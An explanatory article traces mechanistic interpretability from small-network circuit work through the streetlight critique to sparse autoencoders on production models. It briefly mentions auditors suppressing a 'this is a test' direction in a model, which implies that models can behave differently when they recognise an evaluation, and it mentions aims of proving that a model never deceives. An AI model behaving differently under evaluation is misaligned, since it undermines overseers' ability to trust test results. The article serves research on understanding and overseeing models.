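# The 2024–2025 shift in interpretability research from reverse-engineering small networks to practical work on large models

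## Reverse-engineering small neural networks, 2020 to 2023

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, using the network's activations and weights. Researchers began with the ambitious aim of explaining a network's computation completely or nearly so, and their clearest successes came from small networks and simple tasks. In 2024 the leading groups began applying their methods to production models, the large models that companies offer to users. In 2025 some of them also began to judge the methods by how useful they were on practical problems. At the end of that year, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability, which is work chosen and judged by measurable progress on a practical problem, usually in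 safety.

The move to larger models is separate from the change in how researchers measure success. A group can study a production model while still hoping to explain all of it, or test a method's practical use on a small model.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −1 outputs 1 for the inputs 4 and 3, and 0 for the inputs 3 and 4. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input are its activations, and they change with every input. A layer of 500 neurons gives 500 activations, which researchers treat as an arrow in a space of 500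 dimensions.

Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. A final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Even with no layers in between, the path from input token to logits can hold simple word-pair statistics, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

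Two kinds of layer, attention and MLP, write to the stream. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In "Mary lost her keys", for example, a head might carry information about "Mary" to "her". MLP layers consist of neurons and process each position separately.

A feature is a concept that the network represents, usually taken to be a direction in its activations. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Two tools depend on the same idea. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property. For example, a probe trained on activations from sentences labelled French or English learns one weight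 per activation and classifies a sentence as French when the weighted sum passes a threshold. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while auditing it before release.

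A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. Circuits were what the early researchers set out to find.

### The original aim

The programme took shape at OpenAI, in work on an image classifier called InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying the network as biologists study cells, and asked what would emerge if researchers were "willing to spend thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections". They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights join features into circuits that people can read as algorithms, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim.

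Olah and colleagues described a circuit that detects cars. A neuron in a middle layer combines features from the previous layer, responding to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. They made their most careful case for a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle, giving seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. For the most demanding argument, they set all the weights by hand based on their account of the mechanism, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

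Some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods with a benchmark, and others wanted studies with human users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of a natural science, by which a claim about a circuit is good if it is true and falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights are edited. They remarked that the field's usual tests measured whether a method was useful rather than whether it produced true statements. In the pragmatic turn of 2025, researchers went back to judging methods by their usefulness, this time on safety problems.

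By 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, where a new series of papers, the Transformer Circuits Thread, extended the programme to language models. In the first paper, Elhage and colleagues compare their task to that of a programmer trying to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". They planned to start with the simplest possible models and work upwards. The transformers they studied had at most two layers and no MLP layers, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers.

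Elhage and colleagues could read a one-layer model's behaviour directly off its weights. Each head links an earlier token, the current token and a likely next one, as in "keep … in mind". One factor in the head depends on the earlier and current tokens, and another on the earlier and next tokens, so no single head can consider all three jointly. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in the weights. They were still careful about the word "understand", because although nothing about the algorithm remained mysterious, the full table for a single head had about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

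Two-layer models contained a new mechanism, the induction head. It finds an earlier copy of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred once, a second "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. The heads did this even on repeated strings of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help. Large models contain induction heads too, which gave some support to the plan of starting with small models and working up to large ones. The MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, were the obstacle, because the team had had little success in finding neurons there with a clear meaning.

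### Modular addition

A little over a year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) published the best-known complete explanation of a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Neel Nanda did the work as an independent researcher and went on to lead the Google DeepMind team that changed course. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that change to other researchers.

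Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to take two numbers, each from 0 to 112, and output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, just as 9 plus 5 gives 2 on an ordinary clock face. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

Nobody told the network to use trigonometry, but that is what it learned. The embedding places each number on a circle: it turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs by the identities taught in school:

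cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The network now has the angle of the sum. Division by 113 needs no step of its own, because adding 113 to a number turns the angle through a whole number of full circles and leads back to the same point. To score each candidate answer c, the output weights apply one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

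A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, meaning c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would win by only a tiny margin. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up several waves, which reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. With equal weights, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 over the five frequencies, while the correct answer totals 5.

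Periodic patterns in the activations first suggested this account, and patterns alone would have been weak evidence. Nanda and colleagues went on to test it piece by piece:

- They approximated the map from neurons to logits with ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. What was left over had less than 0.55 percent of the map's size.
- They fitted the logits with the five predicted waves, which explained 95 percent of the variance.
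- They found that a simple formula in a single frequency captured most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the network's error by only 3 percent and left its accuracy unchanged.
- They deleted every component of the logits outside the five frequencies, and the error fell by 70 percent. When they instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

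The deletions are the strongest part of the case. They show that the network depends on the proposed mechanism and on almost nothing else.

The explanation also accounted for "grokking", in which networks trained on this task fit the training examples early, fail on new ones for a long time, and then improve abruptly, in this case after about 10,000 passes through the data. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. The trigonometric circuit grew steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while accuracy on new examples hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

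It is unclear how far such a success generalizes. The analysis took a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues wrote that larger models would need automated methods. The follow-up study *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the Fourier method, which splits a signal into waves, is specific to modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even on that task, earlier researchers had found different circuits when they changed the training settings. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had found a dense mass of frequencies and no readable algorithm, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they had used the wrong kind of Fourier transform. The right one reveals the same sparse structure as in addition, and the network reduces multiplication to addition using discrete logarithms. Modular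 multiplication had looked unreadable for years because nobody had applied the right mathematical tool, and nobody knows what the right tool is for most of what a language model does.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The other landmark of the period, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), studied how a real but small language model identifies indirect objects. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a short, readable algorithm solves it. This kind of choice is open to the streetlight critique, which is that researchers favor what is easy to explain.

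Their main tool was path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output, along a chosen route, with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" then dropped, that route mattered. Working backwards from the output, they arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. The core of the circuit has three steps:

1. Duplicate Token Heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before.
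2. S-Inhibition Heads pass this on to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John". What they pass on is mostly the position of the first "John", and only to a lesser degree the name itself.
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two further classes, Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, perform the first step in a different way. The last two classes, Negative Name Mover Heads and Backup Name Mover Heads, were unexpected. The negative heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer, perhaps to make its mistakes less severe. The backup heads take over the copying only when something disables the regular Name Mover Heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular heads at once, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 percent.

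The circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name when Wang and colleagues held every other head's output at an average value. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did about as well, so they added a harder test called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when both lose the same heads. The circuit passed when they removed randomly chosen sets of heads or whole classes of heads. It failed, and did no better than the cruder circuit, when they searched for the most damaging sets. In that search, the gap between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, compared with the full model's original preference of 3.56.

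Wang and colleagues also did not know why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, or how the Induction Heads produce a signal about position. They left the MLP layers out of the analysis, although the model could not do the task when every MLP layer after the first was removed. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found heads with more complicated behaviour.

The researchers also tried to use the circuit. Because the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they wrote passages in which both names appear twice, and the error rate rose from 0.7 to 23 percent. They acknowledged that someone could have found these passages without the circuit, given enough effort. Three years later, comparing interpretability methods with simpler ways to get the same result became central to the field. The task is still used as a benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*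 (2026) uses it to investigate the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

### Superposition

Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads as their units of analysis. To explain the MLP layers, researchers needed to interpret individual neurons, but many neurons responded to several different things. Olah's team had already found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make circuits very hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

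The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in small networks trained on made-up data, whose true features they therefore knew. The simplest of these networks compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is an adjustable offset.

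If a network must store five features in two numbers and the features are often present, it gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. If each feature is only rarely present, the network keeps all five and arranges their directions as a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s. The offset also weakens the reading for the correct feature somewhat, but longer feature vectors compensate for this.

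The readings can mislead when two features occur together. If two non-neighbouring features are both present, each gives a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them gives 0.62. The scheme works only because such collisions are rare. When each of the five features is present one time in twenty, two or more occur together in about 2 percent of inputs. The scheme works much better in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

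The pentagon also shows why single neurons become unreadable. The first of the two stored numbers responds to all five features, so a researcher studying that number alone could not separate them. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the effect in a version of the model with five real neurons in the middle and ten features. Each neuron represented one feature when features were common, but every neuron mixed several when each feature was present in 8 percent of inputs or fewer.

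Superposition was a serious obstacle to the original aim. Elhage and colleagues hoped one day to show that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone, and thought the most promising way was to list all of its features. Superposition meant that listing the model's neurons would not achieve this. It was much less certain that real models behave like the toy ones. The evidence was indirect, in that large networks contain the mixture of readable and unreadable neurons that the toy models predict. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what else would carry over, and doubted that the neat geometry would. Researchers were still disputing the superposition hypothesis in 2026.

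Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, search an ordinary trained model for the directions that its features use, or combine the two. Training without superposition was easy in a toy model but likely to make a large one perform much worse. Searching for directions leaves the model unchanged, and this approach led to sparse autoencoders, but it was difficult at scale. They estimated that for a large language model, researchers would have to break down a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many features as there were neurons.

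## The streetlight critique

By the end of 2022, researchers could explain how networks performed modular addition and how GPT-2 small picked out an indirect object. An old joke became a common way to question the value of such results. A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight, then asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. O'Toole's *Joke* (2013), a post to a language mailing list, traced a version of the story back to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. Social scientists have used the joke since at least the 1960s to warn against studying whatever is easiest to observe.

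In interpretability, the keys are an understanding of large models, and the light falls on small networks and tidy tasks. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers chose their tasks and models because they expected to find a clean explanation.
2. Behaviours chosen in this way are easier to explain than most of what a large model does.
3. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that the same methods will explain large models.

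Hardly anyone disputes the critique's first premise, that researchers tend to study behaviours that are easier to interpret. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists choosing a behaviour as the first step in the usual workflow for finding circuits. Most researchers choose a clearly defined behaviour because its circuit will be easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits behind a vague one.

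The second premise is harder to establish, because nobody had explained a random sample of behaviours for comparison. The team that found the indirect-object circuit still believed it. They suspected that most of what language models do depends on huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb, spread thinly across the network. They had picked indirect objects because the task requires discrete steps, which are more likely to produce discrete components.

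*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured more directly how well people understand individual units in image models. People saw example images for one unit, then judged which new images would activate it strongly. When the new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, people did much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. They did worse as the images became less extreme, and the units that seemed clearest in the easy test did not necessarily stay clear in the harder one. A researcher who looked only at the extremes would have overestimated how well people understood these units.

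How well the conclusion follows depends on how strongly researchers selected for tidy behaviours. Suppose an optimist thinks that half of a large model's behaviours have a short, readable explanation, and a pessimist thinks that one in twenty do. If researchers draw three behaviours at random and explain all three, that result had a 1 in 8 chance on the optimist's view and a 1 in 8,000 chance on the pessimist's, so it favours the optimist by a thousand to one. Now suppose the researchers choose three behaviours because they look tidy, and the optimist gives each attempt a 90% chance of success while the pessimist gives it 80%. The same three successes then favour the optimist by only 1.4 to 1. These probabilities are invented, but three is a realistic number of successes. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the indirect-object circuit "maybe the third example"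 of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

A hand-picked success can still show that something is possible. The indirect-object team wanted to know whether mechanistic interpretability of large language models was doomed. One good example helps a lot in answering that question, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the method will work.

### Who made the argument

The word "streetlight" seems to have entered this debate as self-criticism. In late 2022, the team behind the indirect-object study at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that they liked to call this kind of work "streetlight interpretability". They had looked for tasks on which they expected to succeed, which favoured easy behaviours. They thought their task was probably unrepresentative both of how hard interpretability is in general and of the behaviours people might want to understand. In the paper itself,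 Wang and colleagues had presented the study as a step away from the simple behaviours in small models that were the focus of much earlier work.

Much of this critique had appeared a few months earlier, without the word "streetlight". In July 2022, Räuker, Ho and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI* and objected that researchers often tested their methods on small networks and simple tasks, and that many showed only their best cases. Stephen Casper of MIT, who co-wrote the survey, took the complaint further in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve posts that he began on 9 February 2023. He criticised mechanistic interpretability for cherry-picking results, using toy models and tasks, depending on expert labour that would not scale, and failing to produce tools that engineers could use.

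Later that year, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) built on Casper's posts in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, attacking nearly every reason given for thinking interpretability would make AI safer. Casper and Segerie wrote about cherry-picking and toy problems rather than streetlights. The word returned in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), where a paragraph headed "Streetlight Interpretability" cites the indirect-object paper. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who had helped find the indirect-object circuit, are among Sharkey and Chughtai's co-authors. *The Field of AI Alignment* extends the image to AI safety research as a whole.

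The critics were in regular contact with the people they criticised. Casper thanked Chris Olah and Nanda for discussing his posts, and Segerie thanked Nanda and Alexandre Variengien, another researcher on the indirect-object work, for comments on a draft. Räuker and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability an ambitious but potentially very valuable goal. Casper thought the work on curve detectors and modular addition left little doubt about how those networks worked.

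Casper objected mainly to the amount of exploratory work on toy problems. He wanted it to continue, but not to take up most of the field's effort. Segerie had a similar worry about newcomers. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were on interpretability.

### Four objections

The critique combines several objections, and they have different implications for methods that researchers move to large models.

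One criticism is that the tasks were artificial. Casper argued that a person could easily guess how a network might solve them, which gave researchers an unrealistic advantage. Thinking of the right hypothesis is the hard part of reverse-engineering, and people train neural networks for problems they cannot solve by writing a program. He also showed that the indirect-object circuit covered little of the model's ability. In his example, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Charlie". The algorithm that Wang and colleagues described would drop every repeated name and output the one left over, "Alice".

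This objection is less fair to the work on modular addition, because the network's trigonometric method was not obvious and Nanda and colleagues had to discover it from the activations. If Casper is right about the general pattern, though, the methods will work on the parts of a large model that resemble a simple algorithm and fail on the rest.

The objection to small models is that methods developed on them will either fail on larger models or take too much work. Räuker and colleagues cited capsule networks as a warning. These networks are partly interpretable by design and do very well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but at the time of their survey they had not become competitive on anything harder than CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They added that a small network doing a simple task is sometimes easy to replace with a model that is interpretable from the start.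 Casper was more worried about labour, since experts had produced the circuit explanations by hand. He concluded that automating the search for hypotheses was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability that the AI safety community should prioritise. An automatic method that took little work and stayed accurate as models grew would answer the objection, even if researchers kept choosing tidy tasks.

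Hand-picked examples are a problem in networks of any size. Räuker and colleagues wrote that judging a method by its best cases is like judging a system by the test examples on which it did best. They wanted researchers to explain neurons and subtasks drawn at random or chosen by an adversary. Casper informally compared hand-picked and typical feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made to activate a neuron strongly. The ones on the cover of a well-known paper by Olah's group were easy to describe, while typical ones from a public catalogue were much less clear. If hand-picking is the main problem, the showcased results from large models will look as good as the old ones, but random samples will look much worse.

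Even a hand-picked result can weaken under a harder test. Redwood later tested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. The model kept about 50 percent of its preference for the right name, compared with 87 percent in the original test. It kept only 22 percent when the researchers tested a more specific version of the explanation.

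The remaining objection is that interpretability researchers did not test their methods against simpler baseline methods. Olah's group had used real images to check what its synthetic ones suggested about a neuron, and Casper asked why researchers shouldn't just use the real images. When Borowski and colleagues compared the two in 2020, people predicted a neuron's responses better from real images. Synthetic images may still help to show which part of an image matters, and Casper accepted that they could add something. He objected to crediting interpretability tools for results that would impress nobody if they came from another method.

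Segerie went further and argued that there is probably a better way to do anything people want to use interpretability for. His example was the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which turns each generated picture into a list of numbers, compares that list with those for a set of forbidden concepts, and blocks the picture if the match is too close. The filter is crude, but he thought that interpretability had not yet offered a more convenient tool. If he is right, simple alternatives will be more useful than interpretability methods on large models, even when the explanations those methods produce are correct.

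Researchers can answer the other objections by explaining something harder, larger or chosen at random, but this does not answer the objection about baselines, because a complete and accurate explanation may still be useless for a given job. That objection was therefore a reason to change how success is measured, in addition to the move to larger models that the complaints about toy models supported.

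### The case for toy models

Noam Chomsky has used the joke about the drunk to describe how science works, arguing that science has no choice but to look where there is light. Geneticists learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies, which they chose because the flies were cheap and bred quickly. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, compares interpretability with biology. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have kept studying despite the difficulty.

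Fruit flies can teach us about human genes because the two species inherited many of them from a common ancestor. Small and large networks have no common ancestor, so anyone making the comparison needs another reason to expect the same mechanisms in both. By 2023 the best example of a shared mechanism was induction heads, which appear in both small and large models, but Casper pointed out that the evidence about what they do in large models was mostly correlational. Only work on large models could show how much carries over from small models.

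Nanda defended small, thorough explanations in another way. He told AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, that it is very hard to make progress on a complex system without something you really understand and can build on. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* had already argued for understanding tiny parts of networks "without too much concern for scalability", in the hope that a reasonably complete account of a network's thinking would reveal any plan to do deliberate harm. But Nanda did not think toy models were enough. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he called real models "messy and ugly and cursed" and said ignoring them was a common mistake.

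The best argument for toy models is that researchers can know the right answer in advance. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* used six tasks, two of them on tiny transformers compiled from a known algorithm. If a method picks out the wrong components in those two, researchers can see the mistake. In a production model, a wrong explanation may look just as plausible as the right one. Researchers can therefore use toy models as a quick first test and move on to harder tests only with the methods that pass, since a method that fails is probably not worth trying on a large model.

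The critics accepted much of this reasoning. Räuker and colleagues wanted benchmarks in which researchers use their tools to look for a flaw that someone has planted in a network, and these benchmarks also require knowing the answer in advance. They differed from the defenders mainly in wanting researchers to look for something that resembled a practical problem.

Studying a toy model can even be less misleading than studying a narrow task in a real model. If superposition is common in real models, a researcher who looks only at sentences of one type may see a single clean circuit and miss the overlapping ones that other sentences would activate. A network trained only on the narrow task has much less overlap to miss. This argument supports the work on modular addition better than the work on indirect objects.

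Potts also rejects the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, which led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Segerie agreed that understanding induction heads had helped people design better architectures, but he counted this as a harm because it made AI more capable. Since both accept the example, it is hard to argue that work on toy models had no practical value. Potts concedes more about its value for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step required identifying a circuit in the model. Potts advises his colleagues to analyse problems that matter instead of choosing only toy problems.

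### Results that would have counted against each side

Both sides could easily dismiss an unwelcome result, critics by calling any behaviour easy once someone had explained it, and defenders by saying it was too early to draw conclusions from any failure.

The clearest evidence against the critique would have been a good explanation of something the researchers had not chosen. Casper set such a test in 2023 by publishing two small networks, an MNIST image classifier and a one-layer transformer, and challenging others to recover the program that had generated their training labels. He said a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of a task that the researchers had not cherry-picked. It would have answered only the objection about cherry-picking, since the networks were small and Casper himself called the problem a toy one.

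To answer the objection about baselines, someone would have had to use interpretability to find a flaw in a model that simpler methods had missed or had needed more effort to find. Redwood's misleading passages for GPT-2 small came fairly close. One of the researchers found them after about an hour of thinking about what the circuit would get wrong, but nobody timed a person working without the circuit.

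The defence of small-model research would have been weaker if methods that recovered known circuits in toy models had repeatedly produced wrong or useless results on large ones, or if the mechanisms in small models had proved to have no counterpart in larger ones. Neither side had much evidence of this kind in 2023. Segerie noted that nobody was publicly known to have used an interpretability technique in production on a leading model such as ChatGPT.

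## Sparse autoencoders scaled to production models

Between October 2023 and August 2024, teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind extended sparse autoencoders from a one-layer transformer to some of the largest models then publicly available. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each of these units, called latents, corresponds to one feature of the model.

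### Scaling as part of the ambitious plan

The critics had asked for work on larger models, but the laboratories also had their own reason to scale up, which was the original aim of complete understanding. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, May 2023) returned to Anthropic's hope of listing all of a model's features to show that it would never deceive anyone. Such a claim covers every input, including ones nobody has tried, whereas machine learning researchers usually measure a model's average performance on a familiar range of inputs. Olah thought researchers might be able to support such a claim if they solved superposition and found a way to cope with the size of large models. He called this direction a "north star" and said it had a significant chance of not working.

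A large model might have many millions of features, far too many to examine one at a time. Olah hoped they would fall into families. Some neurons in language models already seemed to do so, with each neuron responding to a particular token in a particular language. He was willing to let AI systems examine the features if necessary, but worried about trusting one AI to check another. He also expected researchers to learn more by following their curiosity than by working backwards from safety goals. Google DeepMind's team decided nearly the opposite in 2025.

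Five months later, Anthropic published its first detailed results in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named scaling to frontier models as one of the most important open questions. They calculated that an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron, reading a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model. They were still optimistic because much of the problem was now engineering, which the large laboratories were good at. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Neither goal involved a practical task. The field was moving to larger models but still measured success as it had before.

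### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic's team had first tried to train models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, single neurons still responded to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a small calculation. Suppose one on-off neuron has to help predict which of four equally likely words comes next, and each word has a feature that identifies it. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model can identify the next word a quarter of the time and otherwise has to choose among three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always has to choose between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore produces a neuron that responds to two features, because the loss is lower.

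They turned instead to finding the features of an ordinary trained model. For an activation x, a sparse autoencoder with m latents computes:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), for each latent i

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by each latent's weights wᵢ, adds an offset bᵢ and applies the ReLU.
2. The results form the sparse code, a list of m strengths that are nearly all zero. The list is usually much longer than the activation itself.
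3. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction dᵢ and adds everything up, together with a fixed offset c, to give the reconstruction x̂.
4. The loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the total strength of the latents. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

The directions have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

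Take an activation of only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and an autoencoder with three latents. Latent A has the direction (1, 0), latent B has (0, 1) and latent C has (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that training has produced these encoders, and that c is zero:

- A computes the first number minus the second: 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.
- B computes the second number minus twice the first: 4 − 6 = −2, which also becomes 0.
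- C computes 2.5 times the sum of the two numbers, minus 12.5: 17.5 − 12.5 = 5.

The sparse code is (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs the activation perfectly. With λ = 1, the loss is 5. Combining 3 of A and 4 of B would also reconstruct it perfectly, but with a loss of 7, so the penalty favours one dedicated latent over a combination of two. For the activation (5, 0), the same encoders give (5, 0, 0), so C stays at zero when A is enough.

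The penalty also makes training favour underestimates of latents' strengths on every input, a side effect called shrinkage. If C's strength is estimated as 4.5 instead of the true 5, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.25 but the penalty falls by 0.5, so the total loss drops from 5 to 4.75. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind fixed this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the step that selects the active latents from the step that estimates their strengths, and penalising only the selection. Their autoencoders needed about half as many active latents to reach comparable accuracy.

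### From one layer to GPT-4

The first autoencoders in this series were trained on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the version of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, that customers were using. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4 and replaced the sparsity penalty with a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. In August, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a large open set of autoencoders for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. These autoencoders set each latent to zero when it falls below its own threshold, and their training penalises the number of active latents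 instead of their total strength.

| Work | Model studied | Latents | Fidelity | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 4,096 in the main run; 131,072 in the largest | 79% of loss recovered; 94.5% in the largest run | 168, or 4%, in the main run |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | At least 65% of variance explained | About 2%, 35% and 65% |
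| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, one layer near the end | 16 million | 98.2% of loss recovered | 7% |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, every layer of the 2B and 9B models and some of the 27B | More than 30 million, across more than 400 autoencoders | Differs by autoencoder | Differs by autoencoder |

A latent is dead if it never activates over a large sample of text, which was 10 million tokens for both Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Dead latents waste computing power, and they became more common as autoencoders grew. In the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. In OpenAI's experiments, up to 90 percent of latents died without preventive measures. OpenAI's team reduced the share to 7 percent with two engineering changes. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a second loss that trains dead latents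 to account for the remaining error.

The fidelity figures cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different things. "Variance explained" compares the reconstruction with the original activation. "Loss recovered" compares how much worse the model's predictions get when researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction with how much worse they get when those activations are set to zero.

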